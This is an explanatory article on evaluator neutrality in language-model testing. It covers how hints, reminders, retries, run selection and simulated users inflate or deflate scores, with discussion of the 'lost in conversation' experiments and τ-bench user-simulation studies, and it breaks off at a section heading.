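# Evaluator neutrality in testing language models

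## What evaluator neutrality means

Evaluator neutrality is the principle that a language model being tested should get the inputs it would get in realistic use. The people running the test should not guide the model towards an answer, keep it on track or help it recover from mistakes, unless that help is part of the test's design and they disclose it in the published results.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to plan a dinner for six and mentions at the start that one guest has a nut allergy. The conversation moves on to wine and timings, and six messages later the model proposes an almond tart. The evaluator types "remember, no nuts", and the model replaces the tart with a lemon sorbet. A grader who checks the menu against the requirements then gives it full marks.

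The menu deserves its score, but it is less clear what the score measures. It can't measure the model's ability to keep track of a requirement through a conversation, because the model failed to do that. It is closer to a measure of what the model achieves with someone who already knows the requirements, reads every line and points out the first mistake. Some hosts would be that careful, but others would glance at the menu on a phone and buy almonds without noticing the mistake.

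### Terms

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as fixing a fault in a program or following a long list of instructions. The evaluator is whoever designs, runs or scores the test, including software that acts for them. Tests of conversation often use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person talking to the model under test. The simulated user counts as part of the evaluator, including when it gives away the answer.

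A prompt is the text that goes into the model, and a run is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the final answer. Many recent tests examine agents. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that can plan and act in complex environments with limited human input. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, manages its memory and carries out its actions, such as running a command or opening a web page. The paper instead calls this software a scaffold, and uses "evaluation harness" for the separate system that hosts and grades the run.

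The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education in the United States defines a construct as the "concept or characteristic the test is designed to measure". Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. The dinner example shows why an evaluator has to name the construct before judging any piece of help. The reminder does little damage if the construct is planning a menu, but it ruins the test if the construct is keeping track of a requirement over a long conversation.

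An evaluator can help a model by steering, stabilising or compensating. Steering points the model towards a particular answer or method, such as by asking a model that is looking for a fault in a program whether it has checked the date format. Stabilising keeps the model consistent. For example, an evaluator might mention a user's nut allergy every third message, whether or not the model has overlooked it. This will probably raise the model's measured stability, which is how consistent its results appear across repeated runs, rewordings or the length of a task. Compensating means doing something the model failed to do or would probably have failed to do, such as quietly correcting a mistyped file name so that the model's program runs.

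The same message can do more than one of these jobs. "Remember, no nuts" is stabilising because it restores an earlier instruction. It is also compensating because the evaluator noticed the error for the model, and for many tasks noticing an error is harder than correcting it.

An intervention is any action during a run that comes from the evaluator rather than the model or agent. Some interventions only remove an incidental obstacle, meaning a barrier unrelated to the capability under test, as when the evaluator restarts a crashed server. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) let people step in while an agent published an iPhone app. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, they recommend allowing this kind of help and recording precisely when, why and how it happened. They also acknowledge that deciding whether an obstacle is incidental or genuine can take judgment.

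### Before, during and after a run

Kirgis and colleagues split the record of a run into inputs, execution and outputs. An evaluator can influence the result at each stage, and the influence is easiest to see during execution, when somebody types something.

Before the run, the evaluator chooses the wording of the task, the worked examples, the background material and the tools the model receives. An evaluator who writes "find the off-by-one error in this function" has already told the model what kind of bug to look for and where. Supplying only the relevant page, when a real user would have supplied the whole folder, also does part of the model's work for it. Tools can matter a lot too. Kirgis and colleagues report that adding a missing tool frequently improves an agent's performance by more than 10%. An evaluator may well be steering a model without knowing it. Kirgis and colleagues point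 out that an agent's instructions come partly from the test, partly from the harness and partly from the company that supplies the model, so reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can take some work.

During a run, an evaluator can affect the result through hints, reminders, leading follow-up questions, rescues and retries. An evaluator who asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers reveals which answers are wrong, even though the question itself contains no information about the task. A model that changes its answer whenever it sees the question will then appear able to check its own work. Retries can also inflate a score. If a model solves a task in 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in three attempts about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Both figures are correct, but an evaluator who restarts stalled runs and reports only the last attempt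 is presenting a number close to the three-attempt rate as if it were the single-attempt rate.

After the runs, the evaluator decides which ones count and how strictly to mark them. It is reasonable to discard a run spoiled by a network failure, but looking for network failures only among the failed runs biases the result. Suppose a model succeeds in five of ten runs, and the evaluator finds a reason to discard two of the five failures. The success rate rises from 50% to 62.5% (five out of eight), though the model and the task haven't changed. Lenient marking also raises the rate, by counting near misses as successes.

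All of these examples push scores up, but neutrality also rules out pushing them down. An evaluator departs from realistic use by withholding a file that any real user would have attached, wording the task more confusingly than a user would, or marking a sound answer wrong over its formatting. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases of this. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results, overly strict margins for numerical answers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%. In some of the tests they reviewed, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of all failed tasks. Some of those errors are surely the agents' own fault, but an evaluator who reads only the final scores cannot tell how many.

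Neutrality is also different from impartiality in a grader, though the two are easily confused. An impartial grader compares answers without favouring one model over another, perhaps without knowing which model wrote which. Impartiality is useful, but it would not have helped in the dinner example, where the grader read the menu correctly and marked it fairly after the model had already received help. Treating all models equally during the run doesn't guarantee neutrality either, since an evaluator can give every model the same generous hint.

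### Older ideas behind the term

"Evaluator neutrality" is not an established term. People who test language models discuss the same problem under other headings, such as construct validity and documenting interventions. The underlying ideas are much older than language models.

In 1904, Wilhelm von Osten was showing people in Berlin a horse named Hans that appeared to read, spell, do arithmetic and recognise musical notes, mostly answering by tapping a hoof. Von Osten believed the horse could do these things, and so did many visitors. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then put Hans through a long series of tests, which he published in *Clever Hans* in 1907.

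Pfungst mainly alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it, so that von Osten could not blame a bad series on a tired or confused animal. When the task was to read a number from a card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For addition, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. When the men knew the sum, he got 29 out of 31. Across all the series, Pfungst put the success rate at 90 to 100% when the questioner knew the answer and at 10% at most when nobody did.

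Pfungst then looked for the cue Hans was using. He fitted the horse with large blinders, and Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. The cue was a movement of the head. After asking the question, the questioner leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners made these movements involuntarily, and spectators who did not know what to look for never saw them. Von Osten's honesty therefore could not prevent the cueing. Keeping the answer from the questioner was also not enough if someone else present knew it. On a calendar test, Hans named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, and the keeper, who was standing by, happened to know the answers for those four.

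In the Hans story, the way trials were counted also influenced the result after the run. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peeked, and Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, which made it appear that Hans did not need visual signs.

Hans is an extreme case because he had none of the skills people credited him with, and his score collapsed without the cue. A language model that gets a reminder may have most of the skill being tested. The reminder then accounts for only part of its score, which makes the help harder to spot.

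The other idea is standardised administration, which in educational and psychological testing means giving everybody the same test in the same way. *Rethinking “Standardization” for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access* (Tindal, 2025) quotes a definition from the American Psychological Association (APA) in which the questions, conditions, scoring and interpretation stay consistent from one occasion to another. The main reference work is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the APA publishes with the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). According to AERA (2021), the collaboration dates from 1966 and the edition current at the time of writing was from 2014.

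In a passage that Tindal quotes, the 2014 edition of the *Standards* allows that scores may become more comparable when the procedure changes for particular people. A history exam in small print measures eyesight as well as history, and reading the questions aloud to a student with poor vision removes the part that has nothing to do with history. The *Standards* call this kind of change an accommodation because it leaves the construct unchanged, and the score remains comparable with everyone else's. A change that alters the construct is a modification. Under NCME's definitions, a score from a modified test may carry a flag warning readers that it may not be comparable.

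Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, separates target skills, which the test exists to measure, from access skills, which a person needs in order to take it. In an exam on test theory, calculating a standard error is a target skill and filling in small circles with a pencil is an access skill. Accommodations should make up only for missing access skills. Lovett also recommends asking whether the same help would raise the scores of students without the disability. If it would, the examiner should check again whether the help is substituting for a target skill.

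That check works fairly well for language models. Restarting a crashed server helps only runs in which a server crashed, whereas a hint about the date format would speed up almost any model. The distinction between target and access also applies, but it depends on the construct. Solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep automated visitors out, is an access skill in a test of programming but part of the target in a test of whether an agent can run an online business without human help.

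Lovett cautions that testing bodies often do not know whether scores with and without an accommodation are comparable, and that only data can settle the question. Lovett also warns that performance with an accommodation may not carry over to situations without it. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large recurring survey of American schoolchildren, dealt with this by publishing both kinds of result when it began to allow accommodations. In 2000 and 2001 it reported split samples in several subjects, with and without the accommodated students, before merging them.

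Schools accommodate students partly because students have a claim to fair treatment. The parallel is limited because a language model has no such claim on its evaluator, whose obligation is to the people who read the score.

### Three claims a test can support

Whether help spoils a test depends on what the evaluator claims from the results. This is also an old point in measurement. At a briefing on the new edition of *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, Camara (2014) and his fellow presenters said, "A test is not valid in itself"; only a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use can be valid. Three interpretations are common for language models: how the model typically performs in use, how it compares with another model on equal terms, and the most it can do.

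A little arithmetic on the dinner example shows how far apart they are. Let p be the chance that the model keeps the nut allergy in view without help, c the chance that somebody catches the slip if it does not, and r the chance that the model then repairs the menu. The share of menus that end up safe is

p + (1 − p) × c × r

With the invented values p = 0.6 and r = 0.9, 60% of the menus are safe if nobody catches any slips, and 96% are safe if the evaluator catches every one.

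Neither figure supports a claim about typical performance in use, because the value of c depends on the users. If real hosts notice the almond tart half the time, the answer is 78%. The evaluator has to find out how often users step in, or imitate them convincingly. An evaluator who always stays silent or always interrupts is making an assumption about users. A claim about typical performance also needs many runs, because it concerns an average.

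A fair comparison tests every model under the same conditions, including the same rule for giving help. Without reminders, a second model with p = 0.9 and the same r would beat the first by 90% to 60%. With a reminder after every slip, the scores would be 99% and 96%, so the lead would shrink from 30 points to 3. Both comparisons are fair, but a reader who cares about unattended use and sees only the scores with reminders will conclude that the models are nearly interchangeable. If the evaluator reminds only the weaker model, that model wins by 96% to 90%.

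Help is often welcome when an evaluator wants to know the most a model can do. Deliberately trying to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation. Kapoor and colleagues argue that policymakers and companies need this measurement as an early warning, since what an agent manages today only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread. They want to learn what an agent can accomplish with enough resources to get around incidental failures, and they say a handful of closely studied runs can be enough. Which help is acceptable still depends on what is being measured. An evaluator testing how good a menu the model can plan may remind it about the nuts as often as necessary and report this in the write-up, but in a test of how long the model can remember the nuts, any reminder would hide whether it had forgotten them.

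Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations of this kind cannot cleanly rank agents, because with so few runs, the variation between runs can exceed the difference between two agents. They also note that when the chance of success is low, a single success shows that the task is feasible but gives very little idea of what to expect from an ordinary attempt.

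## Restating a task during a conversation: the "lost in conversation" experiments

The dinner example used invented numbers for how often a model overlooks a requirement and how much a reminder helps. Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured similar effects in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave language models the same tasks either all at once or bit by bit over a conversation, then tested how much of the performance lost in the bit-by-bit version each of two kinds of reminder would recover. They released the paper in May 2025, and it appeared in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference.

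### Cutting a task into pieces

Most tests give the model a complete task in one message, but people often start with a vague request and add details as they go. To imitate this, Laban and Hayashi split tasks from existing tests into small pieces, which they call shards. In one task, a school arithmetic problem, a boy called Jay is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

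The sharded version has five pieces. The first always states the aim, in this case "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The others add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 in total, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it receives the piece about melting will probably give three hours as its answer.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, proposed how to split each task into pieces, and the researchers checked and edited the results by hand. Together, the pieces had to contain the same information as the original, and all except the first had to make sense in any order. The researchers also dropped any task if listing its pieces in one message lowered the score to less than 80% of the score on the original wording.

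GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, then plays the user. It sees the whole list of pieces and the conversation so far. At each turn it reveals at most one piece, choosing the one that fits best and rewording it to sound natural. If the model under test asks how fast Jay works, the simulated user can answer with the piece that gives his speed. Other software decides whether each reply contains an answer and, if so, grades it. The conversation ends when the model under test gives a correct answer or the pieces run out.

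That stopping rule favours the model. A wrong answer isn't penalised, and the model can try again after each new piece of the task, whereas a model given the whole task at once has only one attempt. A real user who doesn't know the answer can't stop the conversation at the right moment, and might well act on a wrong answer such as "three hours".

Laban and Hayashi compared five conditions:

- FULL gives the model the original task in one message.
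- CONCAT gives it all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.
- SHARDED reveals one piece per turn.
- RECAP runs a SHARDED conversation and then adds a turn that restates every piece and gives the model a last attempt.
- SNOWBALL reveals one piece per turn, but each message also repeats all the earlier pieces.

CONCAT is a control. If a model does well on FULL and CONCAT but badly on SHARDED, the rewording can't be the cause.

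### Not warning the model

Laban and Hayashi gave the model under test the background it needed, such as the layout of a database, but deliberately did not tell it that the details would arrive gradually. They accept that a warning would probably change its behaviour, but they left it out because nobody has this information in advance in practical use. A person who types "How long before Jay's ready?" does not announce that four more facts are coming, and may not know it. A warning would therefore steer the model towards a method (wait, then answer) that the user's own messages don't suggest.

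The one exception was a task about writing captions for tables, where the researchers told the model at every turn to update its caption using everything it had received so far.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, later tested the effect of a warning on five openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using Laban and Hayashi's arithmetic problems. In one variant, they told the model to wait to answer until the user had stated every value the problem required. The instruction raised the scores of two models by about 7 points and lowered the other three by between 5 and 13 points. It also changed the ranking, since Qwen2.5-7B beat OLMo-2-13B by 58.9% to 54.4% without the instruction but lost by 54.1% to 61.3% with it. An evaluator who added the warning out of fairness would have changed the scores without being able to predict which would rise and which would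 fall.

### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can do well on a task once and badly the next time. Laban and Hayashi therefore ran every task ten times in each condition, scored each run from 0 to 100, and calculated three figures per task. Average performance is the mean score. Aptitude is the 90th percentile score, which is roughly what the model achieves in a good run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile score minus the 10th, which measures the gap between a good run and a bad one.

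Suppose a model attempts the same summary task ten times and scores 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90 and 90. Its average performance is 60. Its aptitude is the 90th percentile score, which is 90, and its unreliability is the gap between that and the 10th percentile score of 20, which is 70. A model that scored 60 every time would have the same average.

These measures are coarser for four of the six kinds of task, where an answer is either right or wrong and each run scores 0 or 100. Whether a model solves a problem in two runs out of ten or in eight, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. If a model went from ten correct runs to two, its aptitude would not change, and the whole loss would count as unreliability. A small fall in aptitude can therefore accompany a very large fall in how often the model succeeds.

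### What the models lost

The main experiment covered 15 models from eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small open models. Laban and Hayashi prepared 600 tasks, which involved writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling other software, doing arithmetic, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. Each model attempted each task ten times in FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED, which produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

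Every model did worse on every kind of task when the information arrived in pieces. The average drop from FULL to SHARDED was 39% of the FULL score. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 93.6 to 42.3 on database queries and from 93.8 to 67.9 on arithmetic. Rewording explains little of the drop, since CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores. However, the researchers had already removed the tasks that suffered most from rewording. The stronger models lost about the same share of their scores as the weaker ones. Two models that write out long reasoning before they answer, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

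Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. In SHARDED conversations, the gap between a good and a bad run of the same task was about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models mostly become less dependable rather than less able. The 39% figure is probably a better guide to what a user would notice, given how the percentiles behave on right-or-wrong tasks.

They traced the problem partly to early answers. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first offered an answer in the first fifth of the exchange, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details and then tends to build on those guesses. Even correct programs were 27% longer after a SHARDED conversation than after a single message. The comparison doesn't prove that waiting would help, because the conversations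 in which a model waited may have differed in other ways. When Chen and colleagues instructed models to wait, the instruction backfired for three out of five.

### Two doses of reminding

RECAP and SNOWBALL are stabilising in the sense used above, because they repeat what the user has already said and add no facts. Laban and Hayashi tested them as steps that software around a model might take automatically, but they also work as measured amounts of help from an evaluator. The scores below are averages over four kinds of task: programming, database queries, software calls and arithmetic. The last two rows are calculated from the scores above them.

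| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| CONCAT | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| SHARDED | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| SNOWBALL | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| RECAP | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Share of the gap SNOWBALL recovers | 18% | 31% |
| Share of the gap RECAP recovers | 52% | 44% |

GPT-4o scores 33.9 points lower in SHARDED than in FULL. SNOWBALL recovers 6.2 of those points (18%) and RECAP recovers 17.5 (52%). GPT-4o-mini loses 36.4 points, of which SNOWBALL recovers 11.4 and RECAP 16.1. Laban and Hayashi state that SNOWBALL can make up 15 to 20% of the loss. That fits their scores for GPT-4o, but in their scores for GPT-4o-mini, SNOWBALL recovers nearly a third.

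GPT-4o scores 59.1 without a recap and 76.6 with one. An evaluator who added a recap to every conversation would report only the higher score, and readers might conclude that the model handles information given in pieces fairly well.

RECAP also requires knowing that the conversation is about to end, which no real user knows. The simulated user works from a finite list, so it can tell when it has nothing left to add. A person who has just mentioned the melting snowballs might remember another detail a minute later, and software that passes on the person's messages has even less information about whether more details are coming. Laban and Hayashi call RECAP unrealistic for this reason. People can sum up everything after a bad answer, but they have to recognise that the answer is bad. SNOWBALL doesn't require knowing when the conversation will end. If a company built it into a chat product,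 the repetition would be part of realistic use, and a neutral test of that product would include it.

The amount of repetition doesn't explain which reminder works better. In the five-piece snowball problem, SNOWBALL repeats ten pieces over the conversation (one, then two, then three, then four), while RECAP repeats only five. In both conditions the last message contains the complete task. One difference is that RECAP adds a turn, which gives the model another attempt at the answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026), which reused the method, describes its scoring as taking the best attempt in each conversation. Under that rule, an extra attempt can raise the score but not lower it. A condition with an extra turn that said only "please try again" would have shown how much of RECAP's gain comes from restating the task.

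Even so, much of the performance loss remains after the recap. The final RECAP message holds the same information as CONCAT, yet GPT-4o scores 76.6 with RECAP and 90.9 with CONCAT. The RECAP message differs in that it follows a conversation that includes the model's own wrong answers. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to ask the model to collect everything they have told it and to take the result into a new conversation. An evaluator who did this during a test would be compensating heavily, because the model would start again with a tidy version of the task.

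### Turning down the randomness

Laban and Hayashi also tried to stabilise the models by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is. They ran the main experiment at the default temperature of 1.0. In a smaller experiment with 40 tasks and two models, they lowered it to 0.5 and then to 0, and ran each task 20 times per setting.

Lowering the model's temperature from 1.0 to 0 reduced unreliability on complete tasks (FULL) from 17.8 to 2.8 for GPT-4o and from 16.0 to 6.8 for GPT-4o-mini. In SHARDED conversations, with the simulated user still at 1.0, GPT-4o's unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 49.8 to 51.0. An evaluator who tested only complete tasks at temperature 0 would find both models far more consistent than people would find them in conversation.

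Temperature 0 does not remove all variation, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change which word the model picks. This rarely matters much in a single reply, but in a conversation, one different word early on can change the user's next message, which changes the model's next reply, and so on.

The simulated user also adds variation. Laban and Hayashi also lowered its temperature to 0 while leaving GPT-4o-mini, the model under test, at 1.0, and unreliability fell from 49.8 to 38.5. Some of the inconsistency in the main result was therefore a response to differences in how the evaluator's software phrased and ordered the facts. Real users vary too, so subtracting all of this inconsistency would be wrong, but a very uniform simulated user makes a model appear steadier than it is. With both temperatures at 0, unreliability stayed at around 30 for both tested models.

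### Is one piece per turn too harsh?

Neutrality rules out hindering a model as well as helping it, and few people would describe a snowball problem in five separate messages. Laban and Hayashi acknowledge that their rule of one small piece per turn "can seem unrealistic and adversarial". To test its effect, they took 31 tasks with eight pieces each and merged the pieces into seven, then six, and so on down to one. With just two pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lost a little aptitude and a lot of reliability, and splitting the tasks further made no major difference to reliability. The size of the pieces therefore does not cause the problem, at least for these two models.

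The conversation format alone doesn't cause the drop in scores either. When the researchers gave the two models a German document to translate into English, two sentences at a time, the scores did not fall. Each new pair of sentences only adds to the translation, whereas a new fact in the snowball problem can change the entire answer.

The effects of the simulated user's other features are harder to judge. It always supplies every necessary fact, never misleads the model and never gives up in annoyance. Laban and Hayashi infer that real conversations probably go worse than their simulated ones, but they did not test this with real people. There are also reasons to expect real conversations to go better. In an experiment Laban and Hayashi cite, hired annotators who had to pass on complete tasks through a chat window gave all the details 34% of the time, so a fair number of real conversations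 may resemble FULL. The simulated user also has no instruction to object to mistakes. In a conversation about the calories in some pastries, Llama 3.1 8B first described four irrelevant pastries, a reply that a person might have complained about immediately, and later gave only half of the calculation.

A model also fails if all the pieces of the task have been given and its final reply contains no answer. Chen and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, found that their five models ended 5% to 22% of the arithmetic conversations without offering an answer. Most people would ask for one. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, gave no answer in 13% of the conversations, and scored 61.2 in SHARDED against 89.4 in CONCAT. At best, if asking had produced a correct answer every time, the gap would have shrunk from 28 points to 15. An evaluator who stays strictly silent can therefore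 also distort a result.

### What newer studies find

The models that Laban and Hayashi tested date from 2024 and 2025. Handa and Azad's 2026 study includes several newer ones and applies the same method to systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. The questions require a chain of facts. For example, to answer one of them, a system must identify the state where the radio station WEKL transmits, then that state's largest city, and then when the Real Housewives series from that city began. Handa and Azad split 750 of these questions into pieces and simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models, seven search methods and a version without search.

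Performance still dropped, but by less, when the search software received all the user's messages so far. The average score fell by 11.7%, from 43.6 to 38.5, on a 100-point scale that measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. Unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points.

The two studies used different tasks, so the change from 39% to 11.7% does not show progress. GPT-4o-mini, which was tested in both, lost 44% of its score on Laban and Hayashi's tasks and about 10% on Handa and Azad's, so the same model can appear fragile or fairly robust depending on the task.

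Comparisons within the newer study give better evidence of differences between models. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 44.3 with complete questions and 43.6 in conversation, keeping 98% of its performance. OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, the strongest of the ten, lost 5.4 points. Language models therefore do not inevitably get lost in conversation. Yet Gemma's unreliability almost doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0, because its good runs got better and its bad runs got worse.

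Unreliability did not always rise. When Handa and Azad turned the search off, the average score fell from 23.0 to 19.0, but the spread between good and bad runs stayed the same. The pattern Laban and Hayashi describe, a slight loss of aptitude and a large loss of reliability, seems to depend on the kind of task and system.

Handa and Azad also tested the two reminders with three of the models. In the main version of this test, the search software received only the latest message, so a reminder also gave it earlier parts of the question. For three of the seven search methods, the reminders removed roughly all of the loss, with RECAP recovering between 92% and 123% of the gap and SNOWBALL between 94% and 117%. For the other four, RECAP recovered only 7% to 39%. With BM25, which matches keywords, SNOWBALL did worse than no reminder. The three methods that benefited most use a language model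 to pick out names or keywords before they search, which probably makes them less sensitive to the clumsy wording of a recap. Because the same reminder can erase a model's loss or add to it, depending on the software around the model, an evaluator can't assume that a correction from one test will apply to another.

Training can also reduce the loss. Chen and colleagues trained five models to hold back while information was missing, then answer at the end of a conversation as they would have answered a single message. On the arithmetic problems, scores in conversation rose from 39–61% to 60–82%, closing 75 to 100% of the gap. The training conversations came from the same cutting procedure as the test, so the models had practised a very similar task. The researchers did try one variation, in which the simulated user stated false values and corrected them later. The trained Llama 3.1 8B got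 69.5% right, against 71.0% on the same problems with the usual simulated user.

The remaining possibility is to prompt the model to ask for missing information. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a detector that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the user has given enough information. When the detector indicated that something was missing, the software told the model to ask one clarifying question, and a simulated user replied with a fact it had not yet revealed. Across four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, this did not reliably beat leaving the model alone or giving it a recap at the end. A version that was always told correctly whether information was missing did better by at most 8 percentage points. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining difficulty lies in how the models use the reply.

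## Simulated users who are easier to help than real ones

Laban and Hayashi did not compare their simulated user with real people. Two studies from 2026 made that comparison for a different test, in which a language model plays a customer.

### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent gets tools for reading and changing a database, along with a written policy, which in the shop includes rules such as exchanging only orders that have been delivered. A language model (originally GPT-4) plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see, so the agent has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them. The agent can take at most 30 actions.

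In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will only do one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. Her instructions also describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Yao and colleagues worded the instructions so that every task has exactly one correct outcome. Here, the agent should file a return for the water bottle, change nothing else in the database, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

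When the customer ends the conversation, software compares the final database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for the required figures. The agent passes only if both are right. This makes grading fast and consistent, because nobody has to read the conversation, but a pass doesn't guarantee good service. An agent that files a return without asking the customer to confirm it breaks the shop's policy and can still pass.

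GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models Yao and colleagues tested, solving 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. They also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task in all k attempts.

Yao and colleagues knew that their simulated customer was imperfect. In one conversation, the customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, the agent recommended the wrong lamp, and the customer accepted it without checking. The researchers argue that real customers also have limited knowledge and skill, and that agents have to cope. That's reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether simulated customers make these mistakes as often as real ones. The researchers also revised each customer's instructions, after trial runs with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, until they were sure that no ambiguity remained. This makes the grading fair, but it also removes the muddled requests that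 real customers make.

### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and had three people attempt each of the 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, and the automatic check stayed the same, so only the customer changed.

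The agent passed 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, passing 77.8% of the time with the most favourable ones. Its failure rate was 36.4% with people and 22.2% with the easiest simulated customers, so a company that relied on those simulations would expect about 40% fewer failures than people experienced.

Four of the 31 models were specially trained to imitate users or behave like people, and the agent did worse with them than with real people. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the four models struggle to follow complicated role-playing instructions, not because they are more realistic. One of them, which was supposed to play the customer, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. When the simulated user confuses its role like this, the resulting failures reveal little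 about the agent being tested.

### How simulated customers help

In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for his name, his ZIP code and, if he had it, the order number. The person playing him typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". After an authentication error the agent asked again, and the person tried a username with the same ZIP code. When the agent later asked which order it was, the person replied "I am not sure".

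GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in a full sentence and said it couldn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order number and a refund through PayPal in a single message. GPT-4o needed three turns, compared with eight for the person.

This kind of customer makes up for steps the agent might have missed. If the customer has already mentioned PayPal, the agent can't fail by forgetting to ask how they want the refund. The sharded conversations described above withheld details on purpose, but in τ-bench the model playing the customer decides when to reveal them, and models tend to do so early.

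The same habits appear in the conversations as a whole. People wrote messages of three words or fewer 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. They used words such as "please" and "sorry" in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" for agents. However, they did not change one habit at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes. Politeness seems less likely to matter than giving details early, since a "please" contains no information about the order.

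Simulated customers also tend to react differently from real ones when something goes wrong. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong reservation, and the human customer repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked the agent to help find the right trip, and told it to add three bags to a reservation that did not match the trip. GPT-4o switched to a different request or approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures cover all messages, not just those after an error, so they are only a rough guide to how customers respond to mistakes.

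Zhou and colleagues treat the lack of pushback as another way simulated customers make the agent's job easier. I expect it can also make the job harder. An angry customer may distract the agent or use up its time, but a customer who says "wrong reservation" is also giving it a useful correction. In the lamp example, the agent failed the task because the customer didn't object.

Tests of medical advice can give a model similar help. A complete written case already contains the relevant symptoms, which a patient would otherwise have to pick out and report. Someone with a bad headache may not realise that their stiff neck is worth mentioning. Bean and colleagues designed a randomised trial around this difference, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which they gave models complete written cases and had members of the public use the same models. The written cases test what a model can do with a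 good description, while the results with the public also depend on whether people provide one.

### Resembling people and predicting results

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a simulated customer resembles people. The score averages six parts. Four describe behaviour, one describes how closely the agent's success rates match those with people, and one how closely the simulated customer's ratings of the agent match people's.

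Groups of participants compared with each other scored 92.7, while the best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, slightly below the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 62.1.

A simulated customer can also produce fairly accurate success rates while behaving very little like a person. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the agent's success rates across difficulty levels differed from those with people by an average of 8.1 points, which is no larger than the difference between one group of participants and another. Yet the model scored 26.4 for communication style, while people scored 87.4. Its departures from human behaviour may have cancelled out for this agent and these tasks, but they might not for another agent.

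### When the customer and the automatic check disagree

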